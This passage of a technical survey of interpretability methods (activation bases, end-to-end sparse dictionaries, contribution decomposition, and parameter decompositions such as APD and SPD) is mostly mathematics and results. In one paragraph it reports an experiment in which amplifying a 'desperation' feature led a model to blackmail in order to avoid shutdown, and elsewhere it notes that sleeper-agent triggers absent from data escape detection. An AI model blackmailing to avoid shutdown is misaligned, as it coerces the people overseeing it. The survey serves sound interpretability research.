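If some combination of the activations is zero on all the data, weights can change along that combination without affecting the output, which frees one weight for every unit in the next layer. A combination of the gradients that is always zero also makes the output insensitive to certain small weight changes, though larger ones may still matter. The basis removes these two sources of degeneracy but not a third, which arises when a set of ReLU units switch on for exactly the same inputs, so that one can remix their weights.

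To count what is left, Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective number of parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose outputs differ from the original network's by a mean squared error below ε. Then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2\,\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon).$$

If the error grows quadratically along n directions and is zero along the rest, V is proportional to $\varepsilon^{n/2}$ and the formula gives n. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind this measure, predicts that training favours solutions with a low count and that such solutions generalise better. Degeneracy should therefore be common in trained networks.

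Turning this argument into a usable basis requires the strong assumption that activations and gradients are independent. How much a weight matters depends on the two together, but the method averages each separately. The resulting basis stays the same, apart from sign flips, under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates, unless two directions have equal effects. Principal components lack this property, since stretching one axis can change which directions vary most.

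### Results on small networks and language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared their basis with principal components on four kinds of network. They measured how strongly each feature affected each feature in the next layer, then cut the weakest links first to see how few the network needed.

The new basis was tested on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Among the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP, some received input but had no visible effect on anything later. There were 14 of these across the five models with principal components and 3 with the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were not clearly easier to interpret. An earlier version of the method, which used gradients of the final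 output instead of the next layer, gave nearly identical results in the one model where the two were compared, with 131 and 82 links against 133 and 82 for the later version.

The clearest success was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 units and classified about 47 percent of the test images correctly. The new basis always needed fewer links than principal components, and in one network 25 links between each pair of layers were enough. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction in each layer, whereas principal components spread it over several. The direction in the final layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

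The animal–vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. The researchers therefore set each image's value along it to the average for that image's true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. Some gain was likely because this gave the network part of the answer, but the result confirms that the later layers use the direction as expected.

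The method helped little on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could cut 80 to 95 percent of the links in either the new basis or the principal component basis while increasing the prediction loss by less than 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage. Its first four directions tracked the position of a word in the text, as did those of the principal components. Most of the others were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that interpretation did not explain its moderate activations. In Tinystories-1M, a model with a million parameters trained on simple stories, the new basis consistently needed fewer links in the attention and MLP layers. The researchers had more gradient data for this model, but judged that a similar gain in GPT-2 would not have made the method useful.

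They suspect that the main problem was the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Suppose, for example, that a two-dimensional layer stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Only one feature is active at a time, each is active equally often, and the next layer has one ReLU unit for each. The variance of the activations and the average squared gradient are then the same in every direction, so the SVD doesn't single out any pair of axes, and no pair could give each of the three features its own axis.

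### Dictionaries trained on effects

Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because their dictionaries can contain many more directions than the layer has dimensions. But researchers usually train them only to reconstruct activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead fed the autoencoder's reconstruction into the rest of the network and trained the autoencoder so that the network's output probabilities matched the original ones. They penalized the use of many directions at once and kept the network's own weights fixed.

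The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen because they increased the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Directions active per token | Directions ever active | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Reproduce the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Reproduce the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

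With equal numbers of active directions, dictionaries trained on either new objective increased the loss by less than 45 percent as much as dictionaries trained on ordinary reconstruction. Much of what an ordinary dictionary reconstructs therefore matters little to the output.

But a dictionary trained only to match the output can do so through a normally dormant pathway, as a learned subspace can. The dictionary trained this way produced later activations quite unlike the original ones, and retraining it from a different random start gave quite different directions. Training it to reproduce the later layers' activations as well largely fixed both problems. However, later layers may carry information that nothing uses, and this objective trains the dictionary to keep it. Matching the later layers still seems the better choice, since a feature that changes with the random start is hard to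 attribute to the network.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction objective but changed which directions could take part. An ordinary "TopK" autoencoder keeps the k most active directions on each input and sets the rest to zero. Theirs ranks direction i by

$$z_i + \beta\,z_i\,\lvert d_i\cdot\nabla L\rvert,$$

where $z_i$ is its activation, $d_i$ the direction itself and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the model's prediction loss. The second term estimates how much removing the direction would change the loss. If one direction has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, the ordinary ranking puts the first ahead. With β above about 2.9, the second overtakes it. Olmo and colleagues used a β of 100,000, so the gradient term usually dominated.

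In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, steering with these directions raised the probability of their associated words over five times as much, on average, as steering with ordinary TopK directions. The average was higher because fewer of the new directions had no effect, while the strongest directions in the two dictionaries were about equally strong. With 32 directions active at a time, the share that stayed inactive fell from 43 to 34 percent, though it was only 29 percent for autoencoders trained on the output.

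### Decomposing contributions

These dictionaries still describe activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply a sparse autoencoder to each unit's contribution to the output instead. The simplest measure of a contribution is the unit's activation times the gradient of the output. Their method, CODEC, normally uses integrated gradients, which add up the effect while the input moves from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one:

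$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real input. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the total change in the output y.

The main test used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 50,000 photographs. For each photograph, y was the score of the network's top-ranked class. A channel is one kind of detector applied at every position in the image. The researchers summed each channel's contributions across the image, then trained a dictionary of "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The dictionary had three times as many modes as channels and explained, on average, 85 percent of the variance in contributions.

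In the middle layers, contribution modes matched particular image classes better than modes learned from activations. This is partly because the method measures contributions towards whichever class the network chose. Ablation is a better test. Removing 2 percent of the channels, taken from the two modes most associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced recognition of black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes.

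In a vision transformer's main stream of activations, modes learned from activations matched the classes better than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in a class's activation mode harmed performance on unrelated classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units carry information about a class while pushing the output away from it. Contribution modes were better targets for removal, though less effective than in ResNet-50.

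The researchers also applied CODEC to networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. Different combinations of modes drove the same model cell at different times and changed which visual pattern it was sensitive to. They have not so far trained a dictionary for a language model, and have only timed the calculation of contributions on one with 5.4 billion parameters.

### Saturation, large changes and rare uses

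All these methods use gradients, either to choose directions or to train a dictionary, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For example, min(1, a + b) is already at its maximum when a = b = 1, so both gradients are zero, and so is activation times gradient for each input. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by accumulating gradients as a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises until each reaches ½, so each gets a contribution of ½. But a and b also get ½ each when the function is the product ab, so the contributions don't distinguish the two functions. Averaging over orders of removal has the same weakness.

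Integrated gradients can also miss an effect entirely. When both pairs are unequal in the equality network, the last ReLU receives −1.98, so the gradient of the output is zero for every earlier unit. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline are also zero, because the ReLU's input never rises above zero along the path. Yet flipping p changes the answer, and integrated gradients do detect this effect with a baseline of p = 0 and q = 1. The result therefore depends on the baseline, just as an ablation result depends on the replacement value.

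Even where the gradient is not zero, it can mispredict the effect of a large change. When p = 1 and q = 0, the output falls at a rate of 1.99 as q begins to rise. At that rate, the output would fall by 1.99 by q = 1, but it actually falls by only 0.01 because it stops at zero. Olmo and colleagues likewise found that gradients in GPT-2 predicted the effects of small random changes better than those of large ones. Ablation and steering often make large changes, so a ranking by gradient is best treated as a list of candidates to test.

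Averaging over many inputs helps with saturation, since a direction with no gradient on one input may have one on another. The Local Interaction Basis keeps p and q for this reason. But averaging also hides rare uses of a feature. Suppose a feature equals 1 on a small share r of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the next layer's gradient with respect to it is g when it is on and 0 when it is off. Its variance is about r and its average squared gradient is $rg^2$. The Local Interaction Basis in effect multiplies these to get about $r^2g^2$, while the average of the squared activation times the squared gradient is $rg^2$.

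If the feature is on for one input in 10,000, the method underestimates its importance by a factor of 10,000. Treating activations and gradients as independent therefore causes the largest errors for rarely active features, which are the kind that sparse autoencoders look for in language models. These errors may have contributed to the poor results on GPT-2, along with the limit on the number of features. Dictionaries trained on the output avoid the false assumption of independence, but their training also minimises an average, so including a rare feature in a dictionary of limited size does little to reduce it. No method of this kind can detect that a sleeper agent uses a trigger if the trigger never appears in the data.

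### Predicting steering from downstream connections

A single sensitivity score also doesn't show what a direction affects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, reports a method for examining this directly, using features from a dictionary trained to imitate a language model's MLPs. For each feature, the researchers listed the later features to which it connects most strongly, giving more weight to pairs that tend to be active together.

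The work began with two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Both were active when the model had to name the colour of grass, but only one changed the answer when inhibited, from "green" to "red". That feature connected to later features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other connected mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes.

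To see whether this held more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
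|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to 2.1. The gain is modest and based on only ten groups, but the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, which left a lot of room for new information to help.

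The researchers also tried the method on features related to desperation, in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified.

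Testing a feature on only one prompt can miss its use. Inhibiting the hexadecimal feature had no effect on the question about grass, so a test on that prompt alone would have classed it as unused. Based on the feature's connections, the researchers then asked for the hexadecimal value of green. On this prompt, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

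## Mechanisms as parts of the weights, 2025

A network's weights perform its computation, and its activations are the results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) therefore proposed splitting the weights into mechanisms before defining features. It defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The simplest mechanisms read from one direction in the activations and write to another, so this definition also picks out directions, but only those that some part of the weights uses.

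### Why look in the weights

Braun and colleagues criticized three existing definitions. If any function of the input can be a feature, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If features have to be interpretable, a network can't have features for concepts that people lack. And if a feature is whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron, features of one network depend on neurons in another. The new definition counts "cat or car" as a feature only if the network has weights that specifically handle cats and cars together.

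All of a network's weights, listed in order, form a vector θ in parameter space. Braun and colleagues divide up the weights by treating each mechanism as a vector of the same length. One of their reasons is that training adjusts θ, so parameter space is a natural place to look for what training has built. Another is that the zero vector does nothing and θ does everything the network does, so vectors that do part of the job should lie in between. Such a vector can also cover weights in several neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons, but a single vector could contain all the weights involved. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

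None of this proves that a trained network is a sum of meaningful vectors. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that whether it holds for realistic networks is an empirical question.

Networks leave some weights unused on a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes two ways this happens. The activations may have no component in the direction that the weights read, or the weights may feed a ReLU unit that stays at zero. In the equality network, for example, the first two rows of $W_2$ have no effect when $x_1 = x_2$, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero.

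### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that sum to θ, of which the network needs only a few on any input, and each of which is simple. The aim is the shortest description of what the network does. Each requirement has its own loss, starting with the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 .$$

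To find out which components matter on an input x, APD uses gradients. If the network has d outputs $f_1, \dots, f_d$, component c gets the score

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d \sum_{o=1}^{d} \big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

APD keeps the k components with the highest scores, deletes the others and runs the network again. The second loss is the difference D between the new output and the original one:

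$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta),\; f\big(x \mid \textstyle\sum_{c \in \text{top } k} P_c\big)\Big).$$

For the third requirement, Braun and colleagues measure complexity by rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads. Rank changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train on, so they use singular values instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c \in \text{top } k}\; \sum_{l,m} \lvert\lambda_{c,l,m}\rvert^{p},$$

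where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the m-th singular value of component c in weight matrix l. With p below 1, a single singular value of 2 costs less than two of 1, which favours low rank.

They tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden values and reconstructs them, computing $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Few inputs are active at once, so the network can represent each input as its own direction in the plane, an arrangement called superposition. A column of W matters only when its input is active, which suggests five mechanisms of one column each. An SVD of W could return at most two parts. APD found all five mechanisms, with vectors that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11 percent too short.

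Another network computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions must share neurons. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers deleted half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but changed a lot if they were deleted. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the researchers split the neurons between two layers.

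APD recovered the five columns only after a change in how it computed the scores, and in a hand-built network, small changes to the settings made the results diverge widely. APD also requires choosing k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a realistic network uses per input. Every component is as large as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size.

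Another problem is that the gradients in the equality network are all zero when both pairs are unequal, so every component would score zero and APD would have no basis for choosing among them.

### Why every combination must be removable

Braun and colleagues also describe a way to cheat. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each task that the original network can do, and uses the experts' weights as the components $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$. The last component then makes up the difference:

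$$P_C = \theta - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c .$$

The components now sum to θ, and a single expert reproduces the output on each task, but the experts may work nothing like the original network.

The cheat succeeds only because the test deletes all the other components completely. If half of $P_C$ remains, the result is a mixture of unrelated weights that will probably fail. The stricter test therefore requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant components are deleted in any combination and to any degree.

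Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built a method around this requirement in June 2025. SPD, as they call it, splits each weight matrix into parameter subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad (U_c V_c^{\top})\,a = (V_c\cdot a)\,U_c .$$

A subcomponent reads how far the activations point along $V_c$ and writes that amount along $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets SPD handle superposition. Subcomponents also use far less memory than APD's components.

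Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which may take any value from $g_c(x)$ up to 1:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad W'(x, r) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad r_c \in [0,1].$$

The approximation $f(x \mid W'(x,r)) \approx f(x \mid W)$ must hold for every $r$. An importance of 0 means one can remove any amount of the subcomponent, 1 means all of it must stay, and 0.95 means up to 5 percent can be removed.

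Nobody can check infinitely many values of r, so SPD draws them at random throughout training and penalises any change in the output. A small network for each subcomponent predicts $g_c(x)$ from $V_c \cdot a$. These predictors could avoid all errors by always answering 1, so a further loss pushes importance down. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random masks}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{one layer at a time}} + \beta_3 \sum_c \lvert g_c(x)\rvert^{p}.$$

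The third term repeats the mask test but replaces only one layer, because masking every layer at once gives a noisy training signal. SPD no longer needs k or gradient scores. It also needs no separate loss for simplicity, because its parts have rank one from the start.

### The equality network split by hand

The second weight matrix of the equality network is small enough to split by hand. The following is an illustration, not an output of either method. With activations written as rows,

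$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One part reads $p = h_1 + h_2$, which is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the other reads $q = h_3 + h_4$. The table shows the network's output with these parts removed.

| p, q | Nothing removed | p part removed | q part removed | Both removed |
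|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | same | same | same |
| 1, 0 | different | same | different | same |
| 0, 1 | different | different | same | same |
| 1, 1 | same | different | different | same |

The last row shows why removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together isn't enough. With both parts gone, the network still outputs "same", so by that test neither part is needed. But removing just one of them gives the wrong answer.

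When the parts are only partially removed and p = q = 1, the output stays at zero unless one mask is less than about 0.5 percent of the other, so an importance of 0.005 for each part is enough. If both parts had an importance of 0, only about one in 200 random pairs of masks would reveal the mistake. The 2026 successor to SPD chooses masks adversarially because of this kind of weakness.

The importance loss also helps choose between splits. The Local Interaction Basis picked p + q and p − q as its axes for this network, and $W_2$ splits just as well into two rank-one parts that read these axes. But when exactly one pair is unequal, both parts must be kept in full to hold the output at 0.01. Summed over the four combinations of p and q, their importances total 4, compared with 2.01 for the parts that read p and q. Minimality therefore favours p and q, the variables of the equality algorithm,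 which were not found using sensitivity alone.

It does not always determine a single split, though. One could divide the p part again into a part that reads only $h_1$ and a part that reads only $h_2$, both writing (1, −1, 1, 0). At most one of these units is ever active, so the network would need no more parts per input than before. The sum, the ranks and the total importance would also stay the same. With inputs of 0 and 1, $h_1$ is active only when $x_1$ is larger, so the features would now be "the first is larger" and "the second is larger", a distinction that the network never uses. Choosing between these splits requires another principle, such as merging parts that write the same vector.

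### Which mechanisms SPD recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the toy networks from the APD work and on harder ones. For one of the harder networks, they inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the toy network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. The table compares the learned parts with the columns of W. A perfect match would score 1 on both direction (cosine similarity) and length.

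| Network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden numbers | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden numbers | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 and 2, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 and 10, with identity matrix | not reported | 1.000, 1.031 |

SPD split the two-dimensional identity matrix into only two subcomponents. Sparse dictionaries tend to show feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks the same thing into ever finer features, and a dictionary could describe this matrix with one direction for each of the five inputs. SPD's subcomponents must add up to the weights, which limits how finely it can divide the matrix, because five such subcomponents at full strength would not sum to the identity. The $h_1$ and $h_2$ example shows that this requirement doesn't fully prevent feature splitting.

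In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD and APD both found one part per function in the weights leading into the neurons. In the weights leading out, APD had found roughly one component per function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one mechanism of rank 50, and attribute APD's different result to a badly chosen k.

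They are probably right, since SPD's version also matched the original weights more closely and its parts did not mix functions. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so this result can't count as recovering a known mechanism. SPD's answer also depends on the setting $\beta_3$. With a higher value, SPD too split the outgoing weights into about one part per function. Bushnaq and colleagues reject that version because it reproduces the output less well and gives importances far below 1 to parts that the network needs. This is a sensible reason, but someone still has to judge how much error is acceptable.

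SPD also found the expected parts when the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers, though these results varied with the random starting point. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers. In a transformer, a part's importance may depend on other positions in the text, so the paper's importance predictor also uses information from those positions.

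The first model had two layers with one attention head each. Its task was to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and output the token that had followed it. A well-known circuit called an induction head does this in two steps. First, the token after the special one attends back to it and picks up information about which token came before. Then the final position attends to that later token and copies its identity.

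An attention head uses query and key matrices to determine where to attend and a value matrix to determine what to copy, so the model had six such matrices. SPD needed only one subcomponent in each of five of them, and those were active at the positions expected from the two-step circuit. The sixth, the second layer's value matrix, had 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens, which a single direction can't do unambiguously. The decomposed model matched the original's outputs better than its inner workings. Its attention pattern was close to the original's in the second layer (a divergence of 0.002) but less so in the first (0.385).

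They then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP, one for "obe" and one for "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing one direction for "Woods" did the same for "golf". The model still named Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete, so the suppression had not removed the link from golf to the player.

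With so few examples, a decomposition can reproduce the model's output by building a new mechanism out of weights that the two sentences don't use, instead of finding the model's own. It might, for example, write "golf" in the last layer. Christensen and Smith discouraged this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a new mechanism could not depend on the other layers working with it. But two sentences still leave most of the weights unconstrained. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that parts learned from narrow data are arbitrary in every direction that the data never activate. When they decomposed a 12-layer model on only two short prompts, removing the parts badly disrupted its behaviour on other text. The effects in GPT-2 are good evidence that the suppressed directions matter for these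 facts, but weaker evidence that each is a complete mechanism.

### Decomposing gradients instead

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a different route in April 2025. Their method, L3D, does not split the weights themselves. It compares the network's output on one input with its output $y_r$ on another, randomly chosen input, and asks which changes to the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second. It then learns a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct each of these gradients:

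$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big) \;\approx\; \sum_{c \in \text{top } k} \alpha_c\, v_c ,$$

where $v_c$ is a subnetwork and $\alpha_c$ its contribution.

L3D also found the five mechanisms in the network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent. In a network trained to output weighted sums of its inputs, it recovered the weights of those sums well ($r^2 = 0.92$). The error was higher, at 32 percent, on a deeper network that squares its inputs, partly because the settings allowed fewer than one subnetwork per input on average. Moving the weights along one subnetwork still mainly changed the output that subnetwork belonged to.

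Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters. The error was 40 percent, but many subnetworks were easy to interpret. One, for example, was most relevant after "Thank", where the next word is "you".

Since L3D's subnetworks don't have to sum to the weights, they describe how the output would respond to changes in the weights, not which parts of the present weights produce it. That may be enough for choosing which directions to fine-tune, but it is weaker as a definition of mechanisms, because L3D relies on gradients, as APD does, and would find nothing in the equality network when both pairs are unequal. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether their definition is too restrictive, since it is limited to circuits that only some inputs use and might leave out a kind of scaffolding that every input needs.

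### Mechanisms of higher rank

Several of these results involve mechanisms that read more than one direction. SPD can represent them only as groups of rank-one parts, and the members of a group have little meaning individually. The two-dimensional identity matrix shows why. For any two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ of length 1 at right angles,

$$I = r_1 r_1^{\top} + r_2 r_2^{\top},$$

so the axes can point anywhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that only the sum of such parts means anything, and that there is no reason to expect the same parts from two training runs. For the definition of features, this means that the feature is the whole plane the mechanism reads, and that a researcher who labels one of its axes is labelling an accident of training.

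Someone therefore has to decide which parts belong together. In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could do this by eye. Braun and colleagues had suggested a general rule based on description length. Identifying one of C components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and recording how strongly it acts takes α bits for each rank. Listing two rank-one parts separately costs $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits when both are active, while listing them as one component costs $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$. But a merged component costs that much even when only one of its halves is active. Merging therefore pays only if, among the inputs that activate at least one of the parts, the share that activate both is greater than

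$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

With 1,024 components, the threshold is 44 percent when α = 8 and 17 percent when α = 2. The same two parts could therefore be one mechanism under one setting and two under another, and Braun and colleagues accept that α sets the resolution of the description. This is tolerable if parts tend to be active together either almost always or almost never, but as of 2025 nobody had shown this for a realistic network. A further objection is that it may be impossible to define simplicity without already assuming what the mechanisms are.

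Good reconstruction does not reveal a mechanism's rank either. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network on 30 inputs that switched on in groups of five, expecting one rank-5 mechanism per group. Rank-1 subnetworks did almost as well as rank-5 ones.

The definition is also less informative when a mechanism has very high rank. If all the weights leading out of 50 neurons are one mechanism, the feature it reads is everything those neurons can express. This may be correct, but it provides no more information about individual features than the weight matrix did.

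### What no mechanism reads

Under the mechanism-first definition, information that no mechanism reads is not a feature, even if a probe can easily decode it. In the equality network, the part of $W_2$ that reads p does not use the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so their order is not a feature of the first hidden layer.

It matters, however, whether features are what mechanisms write or what activates them. The first weight matrix also splits into two rank-one parts, one for each pair:

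$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The part for the first pair reads $x_1 - x_2$ and writes this difference along (1, −1, 0, 0), before the ReLU. It is active exactly when the two inputs differ, whichever is larger. Braun and colleagues' wording defines features by what activates a mechanism, so the feature here is whether the inputs differ. If features were defined by what a mechanism writes, the order of the inputs would also be a feature, because the sign of the difference gives their order. But reversing that sign only swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$, which never changes the answer, so Braun and colleagues' wording gives the better result.

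If weights that write information nothing reads form a separate part, the network can do without that part on every input, so no property of the input activates it and it contributes no feature. The case is less clear when a useful part writes $U + J$ and later layers use only $U$. Braun and colleagues expect components to leave out directions with no downstream effect, and APD's simplicity loss encourages this, because dropping $J$ makes the active component smaller. SPD has no such loss, and its training objective is the same whether $J$ stays attached or moves into a separate subcomponent with an importance of 0. An SPD subcomponent can therefore write information that the network doesn't use.

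Importance also depends on the data. Weights that respond only to a sleeper agent's trigger have an importance of 0 if the trigger never appears. The sum must still include them, so a researcher can see that the decomposition contains weights with no known use, which a dictionary trained on activations would not show. But this group also includes useless weights, and it can include a redundant mechanism whose duplicate is enough to reproduce the output. This problem became more pressing once researchers decomposed whole language models.

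## Triviality and circularity in causal definitions, 2025

Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations when it looks for an alignment map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of implementation allows other maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the definition needs some limit on these maps. Without one, and under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, so passing the test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The dilemma in the title is that a limit can also hide real structure. For example, no rotation isolates either pair's relation in the second hidden layer of the equality network.

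### A map that does the computing

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, describe a circuit that solves the equality task in an odd way. It computes two bits,

$$d_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad d_2 = \big[\,[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]\,\big],$$

and its output copies $d_2$. The circuit gets $d_2$ from all four inputs in a single step and never stores whether $x_3$ equals $x_4$. The equality algorithm stores both relations, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and compares them at the end.

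A translation can hide this difference. Let $e_1 = d_1$ and $e_2 = [d_1 = d_2]$. The new bits match the algorithm's variables on every input:

| E₁, E₂ | d₁, d₂ | e₁, e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The translation back sets $d_1 = e_1$ and $d_2 = [e_1 = e_2]$. Suppose both pairs are equal in the base and the first pair is unequal in the source. Copying $e_1$ from the source into the base gives $(e_1, e_2) = (0, 1)$, which translates back to $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 0$. The circuit then outputs "different", as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap also succeeds. Yet overwriting $d_1$ directly in the circuit would change nothing, because the output depends only on $d_2$. The swaps succeed because the translation compares the two relations and writes the result into $d_2$, which the circuit copies to its output.

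No rotation could do this, for the same reason that none worked in the equality network's second hidden layer. If a source differs from the base only because its $d_1$ is 0 instead of 1, it must change the answer to "different" when both pairs are equal in the base, but to "same" when only the first pair is equal. A linear map would change $d_2$ by the same amount in both cases.

### The theorem and its proof

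The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
2. The network is input-injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. The network is output-surjective, which means that at every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the remaining layers give that answer. No input has to produce that setting.
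4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meaning, so the map cannot cheat by relabelling the answers.

A case with 16 inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the equality task and its hidden layer has a different state for each input. If the inputs are numbered from 1 to 16, the map can translate the state for input n into the pair (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so either one is enough to compute any variable of the algorithm.

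If the experimenter copies the first coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 12, the result is (5, 12). No ordinary run produces a mixed pair like this, so the map can translate it back into any unused state. The pair also shows which input each value came from, and this determines the answer the algorithm predicts. By output-surjectivity, some state makes the network give that answer, so the map can be defined to translate the pair into such a state. There are 240 mixed pairs, so the map is in effect a table of 240 answers. Changing the table is enough to make the network "implement" a different algorithm.

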